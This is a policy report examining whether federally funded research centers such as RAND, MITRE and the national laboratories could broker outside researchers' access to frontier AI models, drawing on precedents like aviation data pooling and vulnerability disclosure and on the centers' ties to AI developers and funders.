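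The department had reason to be cautious. Two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. In 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. Congress and the auditors demanded better control after such failures, and requiring more approvals was an obvious way to provide it. Since 2002 the department has been moving toward a different system, in which each laboratory monitors its own performance and the department checks the results. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration called for caution because some laboratories' monitoring was more developed than others'.

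Defense sponsors have also complained about excessive paperwork. In 1995 they told a Defense Science Board task force that reviews of individual tasks had become burdensome, and the centers agreed. The task force decided that the "bureaucratic gauntlet" for justifying noncompetitive work was expensive and did not create the trust it was meant to. It recommended a standing panel of respected outsiders to review how the Defense Department used its centers.

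GAO has complained that agencies know too little about what they are getting. In 2022 it found that the Pentagon's research office, which oversees all ten defense centers, had no guaranteed access to the sponsors' yearly performance assessments and might see that information only when it approved a center's five-year review. The office's officials had also met resistance when they asked sponsors for details such as spending on individual projects. GAO recommended that sponsors provide performance information every year, and the department agreed.

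In 2024, GAO reported similar weaknesses at the Department of Homeland Security. According to Gallo, the department's process for coordinating research might miss some projects at its centers, which could lead to duplicated work. The office that managed the centers also relied on incomplete surveys of people who used the centers' work, and did not fully analyze the written comments.

An agency can easily micromanage a center, for instance by requiring three signatures for a purchase, and still have little idea whether its research is any good. Sponsors of six of the ten defense centers told GAO in 2022 that they struggled to measure effectiveness, partly because research results may take years to appear. Many relied on customer surveys instead. The Army planned to ask whether a study had led to "a viable course of action", which could count against a study that mainly showed a plan should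 be dropped.

GAO examined whether the government got good value and whether its overseers had enough information, not whether sponsors had pressured their centers. Giving officials more performance data, as GAO recommended, would help them find weak or duplicated work, but it would also give them more ways to reward centers they liked. The outside panel that the Defense Science Board proposed would carry less of that risk, as long as its members did not depend on the sponsor.

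### Do long contracts protect candor?

The standard argument for long agreements is that an adviser who must win new business every year has a reason to please the customer. A five-year agreement weakens that incentive. It also helps a center attract good people and keep them long enough to learn the subject, so they can tell when a program office's claims are too optimistic. Section 35.017 lists objectivity and independence as one purpose of the long relationship.

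Supporters also compare the centers, whose analysts work for a separate employer, with the government's own staff. Some sponsors told the Defense Science Board that in-house analysts could absorb their organization's assumptions and come under pressure from commanders on controversial questions. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly said that a civil servant or officer would find it hard to judge equipment designed at the request of a boss or commanding officer.

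These are good reasons to prefer a center to an office inside the agency, but a long agreement guarantees less than they imply. The agreement maintains the relationship, but most of the funding still arrives project by project. A center can be four years from its next review and still need a program office to approve project funding next month. The yearly customer ratings add to this short-term pressure.

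A center also has more to lose when a long relationship ends, because after several decades its staff, buildings and expertise fit one customer, and few others could use them all. Sandia's campaign to avoid a competition showed how far an operator may go to keep its contract. Such an operator may also avoid needless quarrels with the people who decide on renewal. This caution is very hard to document, because an analyst who leaves out a doubtful paragraph or a manager who decides not to propose a study leaves little trace.

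Sponsors also depend on their centers. One defense sponsor justified its choice of center partly by citing expertise the center had built over nearly 70 years, which no competitor could match. A sponsor that cannot easily replace a center has to tolerate some disagreement. But being hard to replace protects the organization more than it protects the person who disagrees. In 1961, for example, the Army kept nearly all of the Operations Research Office but not its director.

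## Have FFRDCs brokered access between rivals or for outsiders before?

FFRDCs have often handled the secrets of competing companies, but usually their own staff, rather than outsiders, have examined them. The centers that regularly admit outside scientists operate telescopes, X-ray sources and supercomputers. The government pays for most of that equipment, so visitors don't need a company's permission to use it.

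Four arrangements come closest to what an access broker would do:

| Arrangement | Whose asset is it? | Who gets in? | Who decides? | What comes out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense data-access pilot | Contractors' data in government files | Researchers employed by the centers | The Defense Department | Analysis for the department |
| ASIAS, an aviation safety system | Airlines' flight data and safety reports | MITRE and approved study teams | A board of government and industry members | Pooled findings for participants |
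| CERT Coordination Center | Knowledge of flaws in vendors' software | The center's staff and the affected vendors | The center | A public notice, normally after 45 days |
| Advanced Photon Source | A government X-ray facility | Outside scientists | The laboratory, advised by outside reviewers | Open research, or private results for a fee |

### The Pentagon's data-access pilot

Section 35.017 lets a center see suppliers' confidential data, but the Trade Secrets Act forbids government employees to disclose such data without the owner's permission. The Defense Department therefore generally had center researchers sign a nondisclosure agreement with each company whose data they needed. This was workable for a study of one weapon. But GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) explains that some of the department's databases hold information from hundreds of contractors,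 so a study that used one of them could need hundreds of agreements.

In 2017 a team at the Software Engineering Institute, the defense center that Carnegie Mellon University runs, wanted updated data on what military software cost and how long it took to build. The office in charge of the database suggested writing to each contractor for permission. The team sent about 100 requests and got no replies. The researchers pointed out that a contractor gains nothing by answering such a letter, and they finished their report without the new data.

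The department's own caution may have been part of the problem. Slides from the Pentagon's acquisition office, OUSD(AT&L), estimated the burden at about 100 agreements per person and mentioned that section 35.017 might already permit the access. Staff of the council that writes the regulation had indicated that the department interpreted it differently from other agencies. In *Issues with Access to Acquisition Data and Information*, RAND listed several workarounds that stood to benefit its own centers, including blanket agreements and a standard contract clause that would give support contractors restricted access.

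The department asked Congress for clearer authority in 2016, and Congress approved a three-year pilot, which began on December 21, 2017. The pilot let officials give a center sensitive data without a separate agreement between its researchers and each company. The companies had already given the department the data under their contracts, so the department controlled access, and a company could no longer block it by not responding.

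In exchange, the centers accepted extra restrictions. Researchers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to the pilot and follow ethics rules written for government employees. A center could use the data only for the contracted work, not for its other research and technology development. Each parent organization had to certify every year that it had reviewed the participating researchers' financial disclosure forms.

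Six of the ten defense centers joined. By September 2019 they had enrolled 33 of their projects, or about 1.5 percent, including 18 from RAND's National Defense Research Institute. Researchers on 11 of the 33 later found that they did not need the access.

The centers that stayed out already had other ways to get data. Lincoln Laboratory usually works with only a few contractors at a time. The Aerospace Corporation still relied on access clauses in the prime contractors' agreements, as it had in the 1960s.

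GAO examined six projects in detail, four of which were finished. In one, the Institute for Defense Analyses studied whether American factories could make enough munitions for several possible wars. It needed production figures from many manufacturers and parts suppliers, and its researchers said that separate agreements with each would have been essentially impossible to get. In another, RAND looked for early signs that an Air Force contractor was running into trouble, and the Air Force paid for a follow-up. A third study, of military software, mainly showed that the department's own data were poor.

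These accounts come from the people who did the studies and the officials who ordered them, and the auditors did not choose the six projects to be representative. Still, the claim that the pilot made some of the work possible is believable, given what happened to the 100 letters.

Legal permission did not always give researchers access. Researchers at RAND's Project AIR FORCE could not open several databases because they had no military or government email addresses. The rules of a database run by a different agency prohibited showing contractors' performance evaluations to anyone outside the government. In another database, whoever uploaded a document controlled who could read it, so researchers had to ask each owner for access.

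The safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. Under one of them, a researcher helping the government choose between bidders was supposed to tell the contracting officer and withdraw if a bidder approached them about a job. None of the six centers' agreements contained this rule, because the department had left it out of the template it gave them.

Only two parent organizations showed the auditors the required certification of financial disclosures, one during the audit and the other after its sponsor had seen a draft of the findings. The rest said they reviewed the forms anyway under their ordinary conflict-of-interest programs, which may be true. But the Pentagon office that ran the pilot did not know that certifications were missing until the auditors mentioned it.

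That office also had no plan for judging whether the pilot had worked. Officials said they had been collecting information mainly for GAO, which Congress had told to review the program. The office had not received basic descriptions of 11 of the 33 projects, which sponsors were supposed to send at the start.

The pilot ended before the department fixed the agreements. GAO closed both of its recommendations on data protection as "not implemented", although the department carried out the other four, on monitoring and evaluation. When the department asked sponsors and centers about violations, none reported any. That is only mildly reassuring, because a center that had misused data would have had to notice and report itself. Congress repealed the law behind the pilot on December 23, 2024, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Use of federally funded research and development centers*. The pilot's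 three years had run out long before, so the repeal may have done little more than remove an expired law.

### Airlines pool their flight data at MITRE

The aviation system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), is a better model for bringing rivals together because the airlines joined voluntarily. It began in 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, pays for ASIAS, and MITRE runs it through the center it operates for the FAA.

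Airlines contribute confidential data recorded during flights, such as speed and altitude. They also contribute confidential reports in which pilots and other employees describe their own mistakes, under a program that protects them from punishment for doing so. By January 2013, ASIAS had data from more than 9 million flights and more than 136,000 employee reports, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013).

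Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how it may collect, store, use and pass on the data. Before sending anything, an airline removes details that would identify the crew or the company. MITRE then combines the airlines' data with public records and government data on weather and air traffic.

An executive board, not MITRE, approves every analysis and assigns teams to carry it out. Its members come from the FAA, NASA, the airlines, aircraft manufacturers and labor unions. The board sends findings to joint government-industry safety teams, which decide whether anyone should act on them. One early study looked at false cockpit warnings in Northern California that planes were too close to the ground. Analysts then used the results to find other parts of the country where the same warnings were common.

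ASIAS shares its results with participants, along with benchmarks that let an airline compare its safety record with the industry's. Neither passengers nor competitors can look up which airline has the most close calls.

#### What the regulator may see

The FAA's inspectors could not use the confidential data either, at least as of 2013. They could use the parts of ASIAS that drew on public sources, but most did not, partly because they could get the same information elsewhere. The FAA said the airlines' voluntary programs were never meant for policing airlines.

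Many inspectors wanted more information. When the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and analysts at 26 field offices, 216 of the 292 who knew something about ASIAS thought that seeing national trends from the confidential programs would improve their oversight. They were not asking for the names of pilots or airlines. Inspectors who learned that a certain kind of error was spreading could check whether the airline they supervised had the same problem.

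In 2009 the FAA promised to give some of its safety staff access to trends the following year, but by the time of the audit it had postponed this to December 2015. Accident investigators made somewhat more progress toward getting access. Avionews' *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB* reported an agreement to give the National Transportation Safety Board summarized information from the system.

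The FAA sponsors MITRE and pays for the work, but unusually for a center, the arrangement keeps the airlines' data away from the FAA employees most likely to use it against the airlines. So a center can withhold data from part of its own sponsor if the sponsor agrees from the outset. The protection still depends on the FAA keeping its word, since the FAA funds the system and has seats on the board.

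#### Why the airlines agreed

Airlines stood to learn about hazards they could not identify alone, since a serious hazard may show up only a few times in one company's flights but form a clear pattern across several companies. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, makes this argument particularly to smaller operators, because many of them fly too little to judge their own risks.

They also had reason to believe that the data would not be used against them. NBAA describes MITRE as a trusted third party that reassures operators worried about privacy, and attributes this to MITRE's role as a nonprofit operator of federal research centers. MITRE gives a similar explanation, citing its own trustworthiness and objectivity. Both organizations were promoting the program, but membership was voluntary and grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013. Those 44 accounted for 95 percent of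 operations by large commercial carriers.

After a Colgan Air flight crashed in 2009, the FAA helped increase participation by urging airlines to set up the kinds of voluntary programs that feed ASIAS. Rosenkrans (2015) reported in *Peripheral Vision* that business operators began joining after seeing how well the methods had worked for airlines. By 2019, participants included 47 airlines, 88 business operators, 12 universities and five manufacturers (NBAA, 2019).

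#### What consent could not fix

Because taking part is voluntary, MITRE gets only what the airlines send. In 2013 the system had recorded flight data for about 41 percent of large carriers' operations. It had no data for several types of aircraft that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60 to 75 percent of its own data because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest. The FAA and MITRE could identify such problems but could only ask the airlines to fix them.

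MITRE thought the sample was large enough to reveal general trends. It was more worried that a hazard peculiar to an airline or aircraft missing from the data would go unnoticed.

An access broker for AI could copy much of this design, including the signed agreements and the separation of safety research from enforcement. The airlines' anonymity would be harder to copy. A finding about 44 airlines doesn't identify any of them, but there are so few frontier developers that anyone in the field could probably guess which one a finding described. A researcher also couldn't use an industry average to learn whether a specific model hides its reasoning.

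The airlines' votes on the executive board are another problem. Most airlines want to know about hazards that could bring down their planes, so letting them help set the research agenda probably does limited harm. An AI developer may have much more to lose from a finding about its own product. If developers sat on a broker's board, they could approve studies of problems they already wanted to solve and reject studies that might embarrass them.

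### Software flaws and the CERT Coordination Center

The Software Engineering Institute has also spent decades as an intermediary between people who find software flaws and the companies that have to fix them. Its CERT Coordination Center began in November 1988, weeks after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers. The Defense Department's research agency wanted one place where experts could coordinate their response to such emergencies.

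Someone who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, or may have written to the vendor and heard nothing. The vendor may fear that the finder will publish the flaw before a repair is ready. The center takes the report, works out which companies have affected products, and contacts those companies privately. This is especially useful when many products share a faulty component, because competing vendors then have to prepare repairs without any of them revealing the problem early.

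Under its long-standing policy, the center publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. It can shorten or extend the period in unusual cases, such as when criminals are already exploiting the flaw or the repair requires changing a technical standard. People who report flaws can ask to remain anonymous, and vendors can add their own statements to the notice.

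Because of the deadline, a vendor can't prevent publication by refusing to answer, though it can explain why it needs more time. Contractors could make the Software Engineering Institute's 100 letters ineffective by ignoring them, but a vendor that ignores the coordination center only loses its chance to prepare.

The center can insist on a deadline because the vendor does not control what the finder knows. Anyone who has bought or downloaded a product can look for flaws in it and publish them without the center's help. An outside researcher cannot examine an unreleased AI model that way. A broker could still set a deadline for disputes over redaction, under which it would publish a passage if the developer had not justified deleting it after, say, 45 days. The developer would have to accept that rule before granting anyone access, and the rule would need an exception for dangerous findings.

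#### The dispute over Tor

The institute's reputation suffered in a dispute over Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Dissidents, journalists and criminals all use it. In 2014 two researchers in the institute's CERT division planned to give a conference talk on how to identify Tor users. The organizers withdrew the talk that July because the institute had not approved the material for release.

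Later that month the Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the network, announced that it had removed a group of computers that spent about five months trying to identify people. It suspected that they were part of the research behind the canceled talk. It also complained that the researchers had given it only hints about the weakness they had found. This looked bad for an institution that asked others to report flaws to the people who could fix them.

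In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called the accusation inaccurate. The university said it sometimes received subpoenas for information about its research, complied with lawful ones, and was not paid for complying.

A federal judge in Seattle confirmed part of the story in February 2016, in the case of Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run an online drug market. The judge wrote that the institute had identified Farrell's internet address during Defense Department-funded research on Tor, and that law enforcement had subpoenaed the address. The order did not support the claim that the FBI had paid for the attack. It also did not establish how many other people the researchers had identified, or who had judged the experiment acceptable on a network that real people were using.

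The conflict-of-interest rules had little to do with this, because the institute was not competing with a company or favoring one. Section 35.017 protects suppliers and the government, and does not cover people whose information a center gathers during research. The same records could also have been subpoenaed from an ordinary university or a private company, so being an FFRDC did not cause the problem. It did mean that the researchers were working for one part of the government when another part asked for their findings.

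This makes record-keeping awkward for a broker. Logs of what visitors do would help developers catch leaks, but a prosecutor or a party to a lawsuit could demand them. They might reveal a researcher's unpublished ideas, an evaluator's private test questions, or the name of an employee who had pointed a visitor to a problem. A broker would need to decide how long to keep its logs and tell both sides in advance how it would respond to a subpoena.

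### Telescopes, X-rays and supercomputers

FFRDCs in the physical sciences have the most experience admitting outsiders. Scientists from universities and companies can apply to use the Energy Department's large research facilities, most of which are at FFRDC laboratories. The National Science Foundation sponsors several national observatories that work in much the same way.

The Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for example, produces very bright X-rays that researchers use to study the structure of proteins, batteries and metals. Before it closed for an upgrade in 2023, more than 5,000 researchers used it in a typical year. There is never enough time on it for everyone who applies, so Argonne turns down some good proposals.

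An applicant describes the experiment and explains why it needs this facility. Scientists from outside the laboratory score the proposal. The laboratory's staff check that the experiment is safe and technically possible, and the laboratory then assigns time, guided by the scores. Since the reviewers work in the same fields as the applicants, some are bound to be competitors, and they must step aside when they have a conflict of interest.

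Researchers who intend to publish pay nothing for their time on the machine. A company can keep its results private if it pays the full cost. The Energy Department has a standard agreement for each kind of work, so visitors do not have to negotiate terms from scratch.

Rivals can share such equipment easily. A group of competing drug companies has long had its own experimental station at the Advanced Photon Source, where each can study its own compounds. As long as each company takes its samples and data home, the next user of the X-rays learns nothing about what it was studying.

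The department's INCITE program awards up to 60 percent of the time on the largest supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and companies and foreign researchers may apply. One set of reviewers judges whether the science is important. A separate review covers whether the applicant's software can make good use of so large a machine, because even a worthwhile project should go to a smaller computer if it would run just as well there. An AI broker could likewise judge first whether a study is worth doing and then how much access it needs.

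At the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, the astronomers who proposed an observation usually have exclusive use of the data for 12 months, after which the observatory opens it to anyone. The delay gives those astronomers a fair chance to publish first, and the automatic release means that others don't have to argue for access.

All of this works because the laboratory or observatory controls the equipment and its sponsor wants outsiders to use it. Argonne does not have to persuade a company to let a chemist use the X-rays. The equipment is also not secret, and users could not copy it. A broker could fairly easily adopt the application forms, the outside reviewers and the two sets of terms, but it would not control the AI systems the way a laboratory controls its equipment.

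### Using secrets and letting others in

The rules in section 35.017 suit a center that uses secrets itself. The center employs the people who see the data, so it can train them, check their investments and dismiss them if they break the rules. It can also limit what it releases, because the sponsor usually wants a conclusion rather than the raw material. Even then, it is possible that nobody will check whether the paperwork exists, as the data-access pilot showed.

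A visiting university researcher, by contrast, has another employer, has to publish to build a career, and may take a job with a rival developer the next year. The section's duties fall on the center, so a broker would have to bind each visitor by contract. It would also have much less leverage over visitors, since it could only sue them or refuse to let them back in.

A broker could avoid some of this by keeping visitors away from the secrets. Outside researchers would propose experiments, and the broker's staff would run them on the developer's model and send back the results. This is close to how ASIAS works, and developers would probably find it the easiest approach to accept. The proposed National Secure Data Service, which would help researchers study confidential government records, involves a similar choice between releasing data and releasing answers.

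Receiving only the requested results would suit a researcher who already knew exactly what to measure. But research on AI models often starts with something unexpected in an output, and a researcher who receives only those results may never see it. The broker's staff would see it and would have to decide whether to mention it, whether the developer's terms allowed them to, and whose discovery it was.

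## How close are FFRDC operators to AI developers and funders?

The organizations most likely to run an access broker already have ties to AI developers or to the people who fund AI research. RAND gets very little money from AI companies, but since 2023 it has accepted at least $37 million from a funder whose main donor invested early in Anthropic. Most of that money was for work on AI and other emerging technology. The Energy Department's laboratories test developers' models for nuclear risks, use those models in their research, and stand to receive free services from the developers. MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute have looser ties, mostly through work on AI security.

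It matters where in the organization each tie lies, because section 35.017 restricts a center much more than the corporation around it.

### RAND's philanthropic money

RAND took in $469.7 million in fiscal 2025, about 71 percent of it from federal agencies, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Private companies supplied $2.9 million, or 0.6 percent. Microsoft, through its Dutch business, is the only major AI company among the named clients. Contributions and foundation grants came to $91.4 million, nearly a fifth of the total.

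Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an important source of RAND's AI money. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for a research fund and a training program in technology policy (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023). That October it gave another $10.5 million, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists under potential risks from advanced AI.

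Good Ventures (2024) and Good Ventures (2025) each record a later gift of $2.5 million to RAND, the second partly for its graduate school and a new center for research on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million for that center. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $10 million over three years for Canary, a project that tests frontier models, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. With the earlier gifts, these add up to $37 million, not counting a gift in July 2024.

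RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was to decide how to spend all these gifts except the Canary money. That made it harder for Open Philanthropy to order a study with a particular answer in mind. It also gave Matheny a reason to keep one funder happy, and an operator can be bad at policing its own president, as the Institute for Defense Analyses was in 2006.

The $16 million from 2023 would equal only about 3 percent of RAND's 2025 revenue. It probably matters much more to RAND's AI work, because RAND uses philanthropy for questions that are "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

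### Two links to Anthropic

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. So he no longer stands to profit personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

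Matheny had a more direct link. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names him as one of five initial trustees of a body designed to eventually elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

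### The dispute over Biden's executive order

That same month, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October, particularly for its fourth section. That section required companies to tell the government about powerful models they were developing and the results of safety tests. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the report in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted the following September.

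Open Philanthropy had faced criticism before the order came out. Fortune (2023) described an earlier Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would immediately restrict technology companies.

Cruz made nearly the opposite complaint, that the order imposed too much regulation, which would discourage newcomers and protect established companies. He cited Open Philanthropy's gifts, Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. His letter wrongly described Matheny as a current trustee, although Matheny had left nine months earlier.

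Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The overlap alone does not show that RAND influenced the order. The official testified on September 19, less than six weeks before Biden signed the long and complicated order. RAND staff may have written the matching passages, or the White House may already have settled on similar ideas by then.

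RAND replied that Matheny had "no role" in the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise on request, according to Fox News. RAND had earlier said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. These statements are compatible with much of what Politico reported, because researchers can answer a request for expertise with a draft, and an institution can help write a policy without its president's involvement.

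Cruz's letter cites no instruction from a donor or a developer about what RAND should recommend. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them. If RAND's donors did this, RAND might not be a neutral broker even though it wasn't taking orders. A broker has to choose which studies deserve scarce access, and staff whose AI work depends on donors worried about catastrophe might rank a study of biological weapons above one of hiring discrimination without feeling any pressure.

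A broker run by RAND would also start with political opponents. Cruz's letter accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans, partly because the Department of Homeland Security had paid it to study misinformation. A broker needs the trust of people who believe that accusation, even if it is unfair.

Open Philanthropy gave at least $21 million of the $37 million after Matheny left the trust. RAND says its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays for it. Its published list of larger donors does not show how much each one gave.

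### Which rules cover RAND's ties?

Open Philanthropy gave its money to RAND as a corporation. Neither the Technology and Security Policy Center nor Canary is one of RAND's four FFRDCs, so Section 35.017 does not clearly require RAND to tell its sponsors about any conflict of interest the gifts create.

The Defense Department's instruction covers more of the corporation, but it would probably allow the gifts, because a parent organization may do outside work for nonprofits. The staff disclosures it requires would not help much either, because disclosing whether an analyst owns shares in Anthropic would not reveal that the analyst's salary comes from someone who does.

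Matheny's trusteeship is a harder case. The Defense Department's rule on trustees who also sit on contractors' boards may not have applied, because Anthropic's trust chooses directors but is not the board. A corporation-wide conflict policy should have covered the position anyway. His resignation dealt with future conflicts, but it came at least a month after Biden signed the order.

### The weapons laboratories and Claude

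At the Energy Department laboratories, the FFRDCs themselves have the ties. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees them for the department.

In April 2024, NNSA began testing whether people could get dangerous nuclear information from Anthropic's Claude. Experts tried to misuse Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic controlled the model but lacked the government experts' knowledge of which answers would help someone build a weapon.

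The testing led Anthropic to build a classifier with NNSA and the laboratories. This AI system separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and checked how the classifier labeled invented prompts. Anthropic then used it on real Claude conversations and said other companies could easily do the same.

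This partnership is good evidence that a developer will let an FFRDC's experts test its models on a very sensitive subject. It also created a possible conflict of interest, because if one of these laboratories later had to judge how well Anthropic prevents nuclear misuse, it would be evaluating a safeguard it had helped to build. A laboratory that had only run the tests would not have this conflict.

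The arrangement also did not bring in outside researchers. The people testing Claude worked for the government or its laboratories, and most could not have shared what they knew with a visiting academic. Testing a model on nuclear topics is an extreme case, but it does not show whether a developer would accept the same laboratory as a host for outside researchers.

### OpenAI on a classified supercomputer

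OpenAI has supplied its models to the laboratories mainly as research tools. In January 2025 it agreed, with Microsoft, to put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from all three weapons laboratories share, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network.

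The model runs on the laboratory's own chips, so OpenAI evidently trusts an FFRDC to hold a working copy. This is a valuable precedent, since secure hosting is one of the hardest practical problems a broker would face. But OpenAI presents the copy as a tool for scientists and does not mention letting them examine or alter the model's internal states.

In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Energy Department on sharing information and planning further projects. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) also describes work with Los Alamos on tests of how AI models affect what scientists can do in a biology laboratory. At an event that also involved Anthropic, more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields. The scientists got an early look at useful tools and gave the developers expert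 feedback meant to inform future systems.

### Testers who are also customers

The laboratories are also customers of AI developers. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

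Buying from a company usually creates a milder conflict of interest than selling to it, because a customer wants to know about a product's faults. The laboratory's scientists might still dislike a finding that took away a tool they relied on. The conflict grows if the company provides the tool for free. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that in October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to speed up science with AI.

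Host (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that these companies are contributing for now in the hope of future revenue. A critical report from an Energy Department laboratory could hurt a developer's chances of earning that revenue, and a developer that felt badly treated could decline to renew its contribution.

The conflict rules apply to these laboratories because they are FFRDCs, but the Defense Department's stricter instruction does not. The Energy Department would have to enforce the rules. Because it signed the memorandum with OpenAI and runs the Genesis Mission, it would be judging whether its own partnerships had compromised its laboratories.

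The February order exposed a different weakness. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump responded on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, with some agencies given six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of the company's technology (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*).

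By October Anthropic was contributing to the Genesis Mission, so the break with the Energy Department was not complete or did not last. But if a broker at Livermore had been hosting outside studies of Claude that February, the researchers could have lost their access over a weapons dispute that had nothing to do with them. Anthropic might also have questioned whether to keep sharing secrets with a center whose sponsor had been ordered to stop dealing with the company.

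### Canary, MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute

RAND's Canary project is much closer to a broker's work than most AI work by FFRDC operators. RAND runs it with METR, one of the evaluators now working inside AI companies. According to RAND's *Canary*, the partners develop ways to test frontier models before release for risks including biological misuse and autonomous behavior, and they share their results with other researchers.

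Philanthropists pay for Canary. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for it from a group of donors, including about $17 million for METR. If the rest went to RAND, its share was about $21 million. Canary still depends on developers, because only they can provide models before release.

Canary would make it awkward for RAND to run a broker, because METR and Canary's own staff would be among the most important applicants. RAND could keep the two projects in separate offices, but the broker's staff would still know which applicants worked with their employer. It would be safer for RAND to give up Canary or let outsiders decide on any application connected with it.

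The Software Engineering Institute is further from frontier testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that it has roughly 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million, and describes its AI work as focused on defense. The same proposal describes the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST as focused on security rather than general model testing. The federation wanted the government to create a new center, so it had a reason to emphasize what the existing ones lack. Still, both descriptions fit the centers' official missions.

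Since 2023 the institute has also had a team that responds to security flaws and incidents in AI systems, as its CERT Coordination Center does for other software. In 2024 its researchers and OpenAI's jointly wrote guidance on testing language models for cybersecurity work. The Defense Department's rules apply to this kind of cooperation because it takes place inside an FFRDC. Agreeing on a test with a developer is reasonable, since the developer knows the model best, but a broker should be wary of letting the developer choose the test others will use to judge it.

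MITRE also collects reports of AI incidents. In October 2024 it began letting organizations share anonymized accounts of attacks on AI systems and failures in them, in return for seeing other members' reports. It worked on this with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, through a research group funded by private members, not a federal sponsor. MITRE pools airlines' safety data in a similar way, but the FAA pays for that system.

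Operators also help the government adopt AI. MITRE gives agencies access to a computing facility, built with Nvidia hardware, where they can test AI systems. RAND's clients in 2025 included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and MITRE. An operator that has recommended a developer's model to an agency may be reluctant to help an outside researcher show that the recommendation was wrong. Neither the non-compete rule nor a check of employees' shareholdings would catch this, because the operator isn't bidding against anyone and its staff may own no shares in the developer.

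### Are private evaluators any more independent?

Developers choose most of the evaluators who now get deep access to their models, and people question these evaluators' independence too. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, described such doubts as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders. RAND looks similar to METR if the only question is who pays for AI testing, because the same donors fund both halves of Canary.

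RAND has a large advantage over an evaluator that studies only frontier models, because most of its revenue comes from government research on other subjects. If every AI developer refused to deal with them, RAND would survive, but the evaluator would have little left to do. MITRE is even less vulnerable to angry developers, though it depends on the government even more than RAND does.

Independence may not be enough to make developers act on what outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports issued since March 2023 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate public response by the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard credited to the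 finding.

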